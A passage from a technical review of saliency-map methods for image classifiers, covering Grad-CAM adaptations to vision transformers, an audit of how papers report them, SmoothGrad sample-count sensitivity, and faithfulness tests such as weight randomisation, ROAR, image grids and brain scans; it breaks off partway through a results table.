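For each head h, Aⱼᵢ is the share of patch i in the row for word j, and H is the number of heads. The formula multiplies each share by its own positive gradient, as LayerCAM does, rather than averaging the gradients first, as Grad-CAM does. Several other attention-based adaptations called Grad-CAM do something similar.

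Other papers in the audit most often reused the Grad-CAM adaptation from ALBEF, a vision-language model by Li and colleagues (2021). One version of the adaptation uses the class token's attention in the last layer of the image encoder, and the other uses cross-attention in the third layer of the part that combines image and text. Li and colleagues found that the cross-attention version located objects more finely. If a paper's only description of its method is "ALBEF's Grad-CAM", it could have used either version.

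Wall and colleagues also made a map for each word at each cross-attention layer of another model, BLIP, using the caption "A dog on a white bed". Different words highlighted different regions, and intermediate layers gave the most localised maps. In late layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished as their gradients approached zero. One remedy is to take the head weights from the text's class token and apply them to the chosen word's attention. Averaging the maps over all words is common, but it gives "a" the same weight as "dog".

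### How the audit worked

On 17 April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from the CVF archive of computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal IEEE Access, which left about 550. They then checked by hand which of these applied Grad-CAM or a related method, such as Grad-CAM++ or LayerCAM, to a network that was at least partly a transformer. If a paper relied on an earlier adaptation of these methods to transformers, they added the earlier work too.

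The auditors read all 175 papers in the final set and recorded the type of network, the task, the purpose of the maps and the source of the method.

| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Own justification, or explicit reference to earlier transformer work for the method | 26 | 15% |
| Earlier transformer work, without saying whether the paper used its method | 18 | 10% |
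| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 presented the adaptations described above and the other 13 reused one of them. Eight of the 13 that reused one followed ALBEF.

Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only to illustrate their results, so missing details may not have affected any reported number. Another 23 built the maps into a working system, for example to choose which patches to keep or to produce a first outline of an object. The remaining 17 used them for quantitative analysis. In the last two groups, 40 papers in total, an unreported choice could change the results.

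### How far to trust the counts

The audit covers three publication sources, so the shares may differ in medical journals or other specialist fields. Wall and colleagues checked what the papers reported but didn't test whether any map was faithful. They point out that a fully described method can still give poor explanations.

Some of the 101 papers may need less justification than the total suggests. Ten papers in the audit used networks that combine convolutional and transformer parts, and citing the original method could be enough for any that applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional layer. Other papers may have accompanying code that supplies the details missing from their text.

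Assigning papers to categories also required judgement, and the audit reports no measure of agreement between independent coders. The main text counts one paper that adopted the *Plug-and-Play VQA* method, while the supplement lists two. Errors of this size wouldn't change the main finding, since the largest category has almost four times as many papers as the category for papers with a clear justification or source.

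### More than 100 maps from one network

Wall and colleagues showed the effect of the choices by making maps from one ViT-B/16 for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the network classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the expected map. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer.

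Twelve blocks, with six places in each and two weightings, give 144 possible maps, and the class token's raw attention adds one per block, for a total of 156. The raw attention maps hardly count as Grad-CAM because they use no gradient, and a few of the others are blank. Excluding these still leaves well over 100 plausible maps, before counting different ways of combining heads or the choice between scores before and after the softmax.

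This one photograph is enough to show that "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16" doesn't identify a single map, but not to determine which combination is best or how often the maps disagree on other images.

### Is Grad-CAM only for convolutional networks?

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, which presents a widely used attribution library, describes Grad-CAM as "applicable only to convolutional models". Using it on transformers calls for caution because tokens can lose their connection to a place in the image, and the class token can leave the patches without gradients. Cheng et al. (2025) show an example in which Grad-CAM on a transformer misses the target objects.

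A strict ban goes too far, however, because some transformers average their final patch tokens instead of using a class token. If a linear classifier follows, the score has the same form as in a convolutional network with global average pooling, so the map values before the ReLU again add up to the score minus its constant term. This applies to Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, if the target layer is the last normalisation before the averaging, which is the layer the pytorch_grad_cam tutorial uses. The map correctly divides the score among the tokens, although each token may still contain information from other patches.

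Standard ViTs have no such guarantee, but researchers can test a fully specified adaptation. *CLIP is also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin et al., 2023) did this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, computing the image's score from either the class token or the average of the patch tokens. Averaging gave more complete and accurate object regions than the class token, though less sharp ones. This was a localisation test, so it doesn't show which map better reflects what CLIP used.

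The second position, that a fully specified adaptation is legitimate, is therefore better. But each adaptation needs its own tests, because results for convolutional networks don't automatically apply to it.

### A 2026 study that names its layer

Naming the layer is not always enough. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 in a comparison of 11 networks. It used Captum's code on the "layernorm_after" layer in the last block and enlarged the maps with bilinear interpolation.

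Cedro and Chlebus describe this layer as the normalisation after the last block, but in the Hugging Face code that uses this name, it is the second normalisation inside the block. It comes after the attention step, so if the classifier used only the class token, the patch gradients there were zero. They don't say whether they included the class token in the average.

Shuffling the pixels of the input images changed the Grad-CAM maps for both transformers by 0.000, to three decimals. This could be because the maps were very faint. They weren't completely blank, because they scored above zero on the measure of positive attribution inside the marked region, where a blank map would have scored zero.

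The order of a layer's dimensions also matters. Captum's Grad-CAM code is written for layers that list channels first and image positions after them. It averages the gradients over positions and then adds up the channels. A ViT layer normally lists tokens first and features second, so unless the user rearranges them, the code averages over features and adds up the tokens. This leaves one number per feature instead of one per patch. For ViT-L/16, the result is 1,024 numbers, which fit a 32×32 grid and could be mistaken for a heatmap, although the cells don't correspond to places in the image.

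Cedro and Chlebus mention reshaping the tokens into a spatial map but don't say at which stage. Xue and colleagues (2025), who classified lung nodules with a transformer, printed a formula with the same problem. It computes one weight per token and then sums over the tokens, so producing a map of the image requires a further step, which they didn't explain.

### Methods built for transformers

Other methods are based on the transformer's own structure. The simplest show raw attention or combine the attention matrices of successive layers, a method called attention rollout. Neither uses the class score, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, each method gives the same map for both classes. Cheng et al. show an example where both methods fail to separate two targets.

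Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) make the map depend on the class by combining attention gradients with relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Eshghi and colleagues note that attention alone is not an explanation, and that skip connections around the attention step complicate the division.

*LeGrad* (2024) uses the gradient with respect to each attention matrix as the map, instead of using it to weight the attention, and then combines the layers. The difference resembles that between the vanilla gradient and gradient times input. If one patch has an attention share of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has a share of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, the weighted values are 0.05 and 0.02, so the first patch ranks higher. With gradients alone, the second ranks higher because a small increase in its share would raise the score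 more.

The value of a comparison with Grad-CAM depends on which version of Grad-CAM it uses. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's part of the last attention layer as the feature map, and called this "the best way we found". Wall and colleagues note that this description doesn't fully specify the matrix or the treatment of heads. Outperforming this version shows only that the new method beat one adaptation of Grad-CAM, and another block or weighting might have done better. The example Cheng et al. show favours their own method, GradToken, so that example is weak evidence about typical images.

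Eshghi and colleagues also describe transformers with several class tokens or learned prompts, where the attention from these tokens or prompts to the patches provides the map. Separating classes, suppressing the background and matching tokens to pixels remain difficult for these methods. The review doesn't combine their results into one ranking because measures from different tests, such as overlap with an object's outline and a deletion score, can't be compared.

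### What a paper needs to report

Based on the recommendations of Wall and colleagues, a reproducible description should state:

- the exact network, the block and the place within the block
- the score whose gradient the method uses, and whether it comes before or after the softmax
- whether the weights come from the class token, the patch tokens or individual attention entries
- the rule for combining features, heads and layers, including where the ReLU comes
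- which tokens the program drops, how it arranges the others, and how it enlarges the map
- for a vision-language model, the text and the words behind the map

This description can be short, as in the following example: "We used the first normalisation in block 12 of ViT-B/16 and the gradient of the predicted class's score before the softmax. We averaged gradients over the 196 patch tokens, applied the ReLU after summing over features, arranged the patches in reading order as a 14×14 grid, and enlarged it with bilinear interpolation." A citation can replace these details only if the cited work provides them. For example, the three papers in the audit that adopted Chefer and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM still needed to state how they handled the attention heads.

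Without this information, readers can't tell whether the authors chose the settings before or after seeing the maps. Suppose each of 12 blocks had an independent 10% chance of producing a map that fell neatly on the dog by luck. At least one would do so 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). Maps from the same network aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but choosing the best-looking of many maps still makes a convincing picture easier to get.

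The audit has no evidence that any author did this deliberately. Someone who tries several layers and keeps the one that "works" may see this as fixing a technical problem. But if they chose the layer because its map highlighted the dog, the map is no longer independent evidence that the network used the dog. Authors can avoid this by choosing the settings on other images first, or by showing the maps from every block.

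## A 2020 study of how sample counts change the maps

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much individual settings matter in seven attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM. They varied one setting at a time across 1,735 ImageNet photographs.

### The networks and the measures

The study used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each. Robust networks go through adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most worsens the prediction, and the network learns from the altered image. This lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation set. All four networks classified all 1,735 photographs in the study correctly, so wrong predictions can't explain differences between their maps.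 Harder photographs might give different results.

Bansal and colleagues compared the maps using three measures, each of which equals 1 for identical maps. Spearman correlation compares the ranking of the pixels, SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and the third measure compares the directions of edges. They also computed deletion, insertion and localisation scores.

### From 50 samples to 800

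For SmoothGrad, the study compared a map made with 50 samples, the usual default, with maps of the same image made with 100, 200, 500 and 800. The noise level σ stayed at 0.15. The table gives the average SSIM between the 50-sample map and the others, and the average of each score. The number after ± is how much a single image's score typically varied (its standard deviation) as the count changed.

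| Network | SSIM | Localisation error | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.274 ± 0.138 | 0.163 ± 0.039 | 0.209 ± 0.045 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.96 | 0.280 ± 0.054 | 0.215 ± 0.009 | 0.243 ± 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.263 ± 0.114 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.98 | 0.257 ± 0.061 | 0.275 ± 0.009 | 0.305 ± 0.010 |

The robust networks' maps hardly changed, but the ordinary networks' maps changed even though they may look stable to the eye. Zhou and colleagues saw a SmoothGrad map of a dog settle at around 50 to 70 samples, and *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) recommends about 50. Both judged example pictures by eye, so their results don't contradict the lower SSIM values.

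On one photograph in the study, pixel differences between the 50-sample and 800-sample maps were over five times larger for the ordinary ResNet than for the robust one. According to the supplement to *SAM*, the two networks' SSIM values differed more on this photograph than on any other (0.36 and 0.92). The absolute differences added up to 2,687 for the ordinary network and 480 for the robust one. Averaged over 224×224 pixels, that is about 0.054 and 0.010 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1.

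Scaling may explain some of this difference. Bansal and colleagues divided each SmoothGrad map by its largest absolute value, so one extreme pixel affects all the others. If extra samples lower that pixel from 10 to 8 and leave the rest unchanged, all the other values in the rescaled map grow by 25%. This affects pixel differences but not Spearman correlation.

Localisation error varied the most relative to its average. If the study scored each map as a pass or fail, as in the Grad-CAM localisation test, a small change in a map's box could reverse its result. The ordinary ResNet's ±0.114 would then mean that at least a fifth of the photographs switched between pass and fail as the sample count changed.

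The insertion and deletion scores are poor at every count. As the paper describes them, both tests fill the missing pixels with zeros. Deleting pixels from the top of the ranking then produces the same images as inserting them from the bottom, so a map's deletion score equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, but the average deletion score was higher than the average insertion score on all four networks, so the reversed ranking would have done better on average. A likely reason is that the maps keep the sign of the gradient. A dark pixel with a negative gradient can support the class, but it ends up at the bottom of the ranking. These scores show how much results can vary, but they don't help much in choosing a count.

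### Why dataset averages hide the changes

Bansal and colleagues mainly found that a single explanation's score can change considerably while the average over the dataset barely changes. If a new setting raises one photograph's deletion score from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers another's from 0.30 to 0.20, the average stays at 0.25. Someone who sees only the average would conclude that the setting doesn't matter, although the first explanation became much worse and the second much better.

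Averaging cancels random changes far better than systematic ones. If the errors on different images are independent, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks them by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735. The results for LIME fit this pattern. LIME uses a random seed to choose which groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, to hide. A photograph's insertion score on the ordinary ResNet typically varied by 0.042 between seeds, and independent errors of that size would move the dataset average by only 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels moved the average about 130 times as much as changing the seed, probably because it pushed most photographs' scores in the same direction.

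The study didn't compare dataset averages across different SmoothGrad sample counts, so the evidence that averages hide the variation is strong for random seeds but only indirect for sample counts.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested three realistic combinations of settings for each of Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT. Most changes made no significant difference to the scores on ImageNet. The exception was a noise setting in Expected Gradients that works much like SmoothGrad's σ. These results do not necessarily contradict the 2020 study, because the benchmark compared the distribution of scores over many images, which can stay the same when the scores of individual images change. In the example with two photographs, the scores are 0.20 and 0.30 both before and after the change, so a comparison of distributions would find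 no difference.

Reporting the average absolute change per image would reveal the problem. In the example, the average absolute change is 0.10, while the average itself does not change.

### Sampling error or a different explanation

Bansal and colleagues treat the difference between maps made with 50 and 800 samples as sensitivity to a setting, but it may be ordinary sampling error. With σ fixed, both maps estimate the same quantity, and the 50-sample map has four times the random error. If the maps use independent noise, about 94% of the variance of their difference comes from the 50-sample map. The experiment would then mainly measure how noisy that map is, and the difference would disappear if both maps used enough samples.

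The study varied the random seed for LIME and another method, Meaningful Perturbation, but not for SmoothGrad. Repeating SmoothGrad with new seeds at both 50 and 800 samples would directly test whether sampling error is the cause. If it is, two independent 800-sample maps should be much more alike than two 50-sample maps.

*GeoXplain* (2026) includes a test of this kind for RISE, which hides random parts of the input and scores each part by the model's output when that part is visible. On weather-forecasting models, the average correlation between independent runs rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If runs differ only because of sampling error and two of them have a correlation of r, runs with 32 times as many masks should have a correlation of 32r/(1 + 31r). For r = 0.06, this is 0.67, close to the measured 0.68. The test covered only nine case variants and a different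 method, but it shows how poorly two runs can agree when they use too few samples.

Changing σ, unlike changing the sample count, changes the blur. When Bansal and colleagues compared σ = 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest SSIM for any photograph on the ordinary ResNet was 0.14, against 0.36 when they varied the sample count. More samples can't remove the differences between maps that come from the blur. But each map also has its own sampling error, so measuring the effect of σ alone would require a high sample count at every noise level.

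The Sliding Patch method has no sampling error. It covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the class probability falls. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide against a blank background. Patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map because they hid too little of the ball to affect the prediction. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. The maps differ because they show the effects of hiding squares of different sizes, so extra computation will not make them match.

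Even changing the patch width from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 affected some scores. On the ordinary ResNet, the maps stayed very similar, with an average SSIM of 0.96, but a photograph's localisation error typically varied by 0.118.

### Does smoothing mislead?

Bansal and colleagues also compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet with vanilla gradient maps of the robust one. Without smoothing, the average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.239. It rose steadily with the sample count, to about 1.4 times that value. Guided Backpropagation raised the average SSIM to 0.377. They warned that such methods could lead people to think that two very different networks work in the same way.

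The supplement makes a similar comparison for Integrated Gradients, using gradient times input for the robust network. It varies the number of trials (10, 50 or 100) and keeps 100 points on each path. In its formula, each trial has its own baseline, so extra trials average over more baselines but don't make the integral more accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't test the step count m. In the example shown, switching from gradient times input to Integrated Gradients with ten trials raised SSIM with the robust network's map from 0.791 to 0.865, and increasing the trials to 100 raised it only to 0.877.

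Another possible explanation for the SmoothGrad result is that the extra samples only remove random error, which can hide an existing similarity. For example, if the exact smoothed map has a correlation of 0.5 with the robust network's map, and sampling error makes up half the variance of the 50-sample map, the expected correlation is 0.35 with 50 samples and 0.49 with 800.

Research on robust classifiers also gives a reason to expect the similarity. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by blurring it with random noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that the gradients of such classifiers match recognisable features, as those of adversarially trained networks do. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain SmoothGrad's clear maps as part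 of the same phenomenon. They prove that, for very small noise, a model's gradient lies along realistic changes to an image to the same degree that the model ignores unrealistic ones. Robust networks ignore many unrealistic changes, so their gradients should follow the visible object. SmoothGrad, however, blurs a network that may never have learned to handle noisy images, so this argument doesn't fully cover it.

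Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, give more direct evidence for shared structure. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps before and after smoothing with 100 samples and 15% noise. They also compared networks with different architectures, including the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. Overlap in the table is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in either map's top 500.

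| Networks compared | Method | SSIM before and after | Overlap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | Vanilla gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270, 0.326 | 0.085, 0.163 |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.110, 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Vanilla gradient | 0.095, 0.140 | 0.025, 0.068 |
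| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268, 0.242 | 0.053, 0.121 |

Smoothing increased the overlap in every comparison, although SSIM sometimes fell. For the vanilla gradient in the first row, the number of shared pixels rose from about 57 to about 109, whereas two random choices of 500 pixels from a 224×224 image would share about five. This fits the idea that smoothing reveals features that both networks use. The increase could also arise partly because smoothed maps tend to highlight strong edges, whatever the network has learned.

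The warning and the alternative reading are compatible. Two networks can rely on many of the same features and still differ in important ways, as the accuracy gap of almost 20 percentage points between the two ResNets shows. Ye and Farnia also find that smoothed maps differ more from the vanilla gradient as σ grows. They therefore recommend less smoothing for investigating one network's mistakes, and more for finding patterns in the data that don't depend on a particular network.

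Taking more SmoothGrad samples can't remove the differences between networks that come from training. For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and other randomness in training. In the vanilla gradient maps, the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the signal they shared. SmoothGrad maps also varied from network to network. Averaging the maps of tens of networks revealed the shared signal, but the average explains the data better than it explains any single network's decision.

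### What robust training does to stability

Robust networks should need fewer samples because their gradients vary less between noisy copies of an image. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a bound on SmoothGrad's sampling error that depends on the network's largest gradient and the sample count. If the fivefold pixel difference in the 2020 study were entirely sampling error, the ordinary ResNet would need about 31 times as many samples to match the robust one on that photograph.

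Bansal and colleagues also added noise to the image itself and compared the vanilla gradient maps before and after. The Spearman correlation between the two maps was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Across four settings and all three scores, the scores of single explanations varied 2.4 times less for the robust networks. The study presented the visible structure in these networks' gradients as new, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already described it.

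Robust networks don't have this advantage with every method. When the patch width in Sliding Patch ranged from 5 to 53 pixels, the average SSIM was 0.82 for the ordinary ResNet and 0.69 for the robust one. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels, which is different from making it less sensitive to a hidden square.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) confirms part of the 2020 result and qualifies another. On three image datasets, adversarial training made vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients maps steadier under input noise. But it worsened relative output stability, which measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's output. For the vanilla gradient, this measure (lower is better) rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on small pictures of clothing, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, and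 from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

These increases are weaker evidence of instability than they seem, because the measure divides by the change in the output. Adversarial training is meant to reduce that change, so the measure can rise even if the map changes no more than before. Blurring the network's feature maps during adversarial training lowered the three values to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77.

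Accuracy on ImageNette still fell, from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the added blur. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a change that takes less compute. Replacing the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50 made its maps much less sensitive to small changes in the input, but could reduce accuracy significantly. Each of these changes also produces a different network, so a steadier map of the new network doesn't explain the original network's decisions.

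## Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

Even a perfectly stable attribution map can have little to do with how the network works. Researchers can test for this by changing the network and checking whether the map changes too, or by setting a task in which they know which parts of the input could have mattered.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map of what a trained network does should change if random numbers replace the trained weights. They randomised the layers of an Inception v3 classifier one after another, starting with the one nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

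The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps still showed crisp outlines of the object after the upper layers' weights had been randomized.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions changed, but their absolute values still traced the object. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, so for a white digit on a black background, even a network with random weights produces a map in the shape of the digit. Whether the method passes therefore depends partly on whether the map shows signed or absolute values.

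Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map reflects the model, since a method that drew fresh noise for every network would also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They added that channels with large activations below the randomised layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. The test can detect a method that largely ignores the weights, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

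In a 2026 version of the test, Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers chosen at random and scored each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old map and the new one. On a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 0.994 and Grad-CAM 0.904. Chance alone produces about this difference, so it isn't evidence that Integrated Gradients depends more on the weights. Two unrelated maps of 49 independent values, the size of Grad-CAM's grid here, have an average absolute correlation of about 0.12, which gives a score of 0.88. With one value for each of 50,176 pixels, the score for unrelated maps is 0.996. Both methods' maps had therefore lost practically all resemblance to the originals. On a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, Integrated Gradients scored 0.713 and Grad-CAM 0.593, so their maps kept some of the original structure.

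### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", produced the earlier finding that ordinary SmoothGrad gained nothing from its extra computation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If a ranking finds the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing randomly ranked pixels does. Without retraining, the network might fail on the altered images only because it had never seen any.

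Photographs were highly redundant. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network still classified about 63.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. Removing pixels in the order given by the vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients or plain SmoothGrad lowered accuracy no more than random removal did, while using the order given by Squared SmoothGrad or VarGrad lowered it far more. The benchmark didn't include Grad-CAM.

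Each SmoothGrad variant combined only 15 maps, which may have hurt the plain version most. If a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 over the noisy copies and a standard deviation of 1, the signed average of 15 samples has a standard error of 0.26, more than twice the mean itself. The average of the squares is about 1.01, with a standard error of only 0.37. The same 15 gradients can therefore give a usable squared map and a signed map that is mostly noise. Repeating the test with several hundred samples would show how much of plain SmoothGrad's failure comes from the small sample count.

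ROAR also measures something slightly different from faithfulness, because it trains a new network for each accuracy figure. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A correct map ranks that feature first, but after its removal the retrained network uses the other, so accuracy stays the same and the map looks no better than a random one. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map covers exactly the bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a new network can learn to recognise birds. Both effects can give a good method a poor ROAR score, so such a score is weaker evidence against a method than it first appears.

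### Grids of photographs

Rao and colleagues joined four ImageNet photographs into a 2×2 grid in which only one photograph should matter for a given class. They measured what share of the positive attribution for that class fell on its photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and made 2,000 maps per method.

In an ordinary network, a dog in one corner may raise the score for a different breed in another corner, so a map that highlights both dogs may be right. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers also built a version in which each photograph had its own classifier and couldn't affect the scores of the others. Two photographs in each of these grids belonged to the same class, but only one was connected to the score under test.

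Integrated Gradients scored nearly perfectly on the disconnected grids. The design guaranteed this, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, since its single weight per channel applies to the whole grid. This is definitely an error, because one of those photographs could not have affected the score. A perfect result is much weaker evidence that a map is correct, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A map that highlighted only the empty background of the connected photograph would also get a perfect result.

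On the ordinary grids, the ranking depended on the layer where each method was applied. Integrated Gradients computed for pixels localised poorly, while Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer did well, but Grad-CAM had the easier task because it skipped most of the network. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when the researchers applied it to the same feature maps, and Grad-CAM did poorly when they moved it to earlier layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where people usually apply it. The pattern held for seven convolutional networks.

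Blurring the finished pixel map also closed the gap. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients with a very wide blur (a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a 448×448 image) beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring helps because the score counts only positive values. Suppose the attributions alternate between 3 and −2 in the correct photograph and between 2 and −3 in another. The correct photograph has 60% of the positive attribution. After blurring, its values are all close to 0.5 and the other photograph's are close to −0.5, so its share rises to about 100%.

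With about half that blur, the two methods also agreed more closely on which grids were easy. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. The same blur barely improved gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the values inside the network. The researchers suspect that re-centring scrambles the signs that blurring relies on. A blur this wide suits a test in which the right answer fills a quarter of the image, but it would erase a small tumour from the map.

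SmoothGrad did worse than blurring at improving Integrated Gradients. Rao and colleagues tested it at the best noise level they found between 1% and 30%, but with only 15 samples. Averaging 15 copies reduces independent noise about fourfold. A blur with a standard deviation of 32 pixels effectively averages about 11,000 neighbouring pixels and would reduce such noise about a hundredfold. More samples should therefore help SmoothGrad, but might not be enough to match blurring, because even SmoothGrad's exact map can have positive and negative values side by side.

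### Brain scans with a known target region

Tests with known answers can also use real images. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks on about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Each network predicted one measurement of one region, such as the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. Before training, the researchers subtracted from each measurement the part they could predict from other regions. When they blanked out the target region and trained again, the networks explained at most 4% of the variation in any of the eight measurements below.

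The table shows how often a map ranked the correct region in its top three out of about 100. The middle column uses whichever of four layers worked best for that measurement, a choice that requires knowing the correct region.

| Measurement | Grad-CAM, last layer | Grad-CAM, best layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 71% | 90% | 99% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 28% | 99% |
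| Caudate, volume | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 65% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 4% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 61% | 99% |

The choice of layer doesn't explain Grad-CAM's failure, since even the best layer for each measurement averages only 52%. A DenseNet-121 produced the same overall pattern as the ResNet-50 in the main tests. Siegel and colleagues suggest that small or faint structures get lost in the coarse last layer, while earlier layers give noisy, fragmented maps.

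Grad-CAM's last step, which sets negative values to zero, may also have lowered its hit rate. This step makes sense for a class score, where negative values count against the class. But these networks predicted a number, and for a person with an unusually small caudate, the evidence for "small" may well be negative. The evaluation took absolute values to count evidence in either direction, but standard Grad-CAM had already removed the negative values. This could cause many misses, but probably not enough to fully explain the 0% hit rate for the putamen.

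The study ran SmoothGrad with its library's defaults of 20 samples and a noise level of 0.1. Tuning could hardly have improved a hit rate of 99%. The defaults matter more for the study's other main result, that the ranking reversed on ImageNet photographs, where Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. Siegel and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM suits photographs, which have large, clearly bounded objects, and fails on brain scans.

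That is plausible, but the two tests also processed the maps differently. For brain scans, the researchers took absolute values and blurred the maps by 4 mm. For photographs, they discarded negative values and reported no blurring. The grid tests show how much blurring can help a noisy gradient map, so the difference in blurring could explain part of the reversal. So could the use of 20 samples on photographs without checking whether that was enough. Repeating the ImageNet test with blurred maps and more samples would show whether either did. The cutoff for faint values is a less likely cause. The researchers chose it by looking at the scores, but giving each method its own best cutoff left the ranking unchanged.

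The claim that the networks could use only the target region is too strong. Suppose the caudate's volume is the sum of a part that depends on head size and a local part, and the network has to predict the local part. The best approach is to measure the caudate and subtract the effect of head size. Blanking out the caudate makes the prediction fail completely, because head size alone gives no information about the local part. But the intact network uses both, so a faithful map should show both. According to the supplement, such outside evidence is plausible, but biomedical maps should give priority to regions directly related to the target. That priority is reasonable for a doctor, but it is a different criterion from faithfulness to the model. This problem weakens the study's scores for attribution outside the target more than its hit rates, because a map that includes head size can still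 rank the caudate among its top three regions.

The study supports SmoothGrad over Grad-CAM for this kind of data, but it doesn't show that averaging over noisy copies was the reason. It didn't include the vanilla gradient for comparison, and gradient times input, which uses a single gradient, also did well. It didn't test Integrated Gradients either. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline, since a black voxel (a 3D pixel) in a brain scan means there is no brain tissue there, rather than being a neutral value.

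### Larger models and marked regions

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger networks give better maps. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks on chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and X-rays showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Each dataset came with outlines of the relevant region. For an outline containing K pixels, their main score was the share of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that fell inside the outline. A random ranking's score would equal, on average, the share of the image that the outline covers, which the table gives as the chance level.

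| Dataset | Chance | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Networks on which Grad-CAM scored higher |
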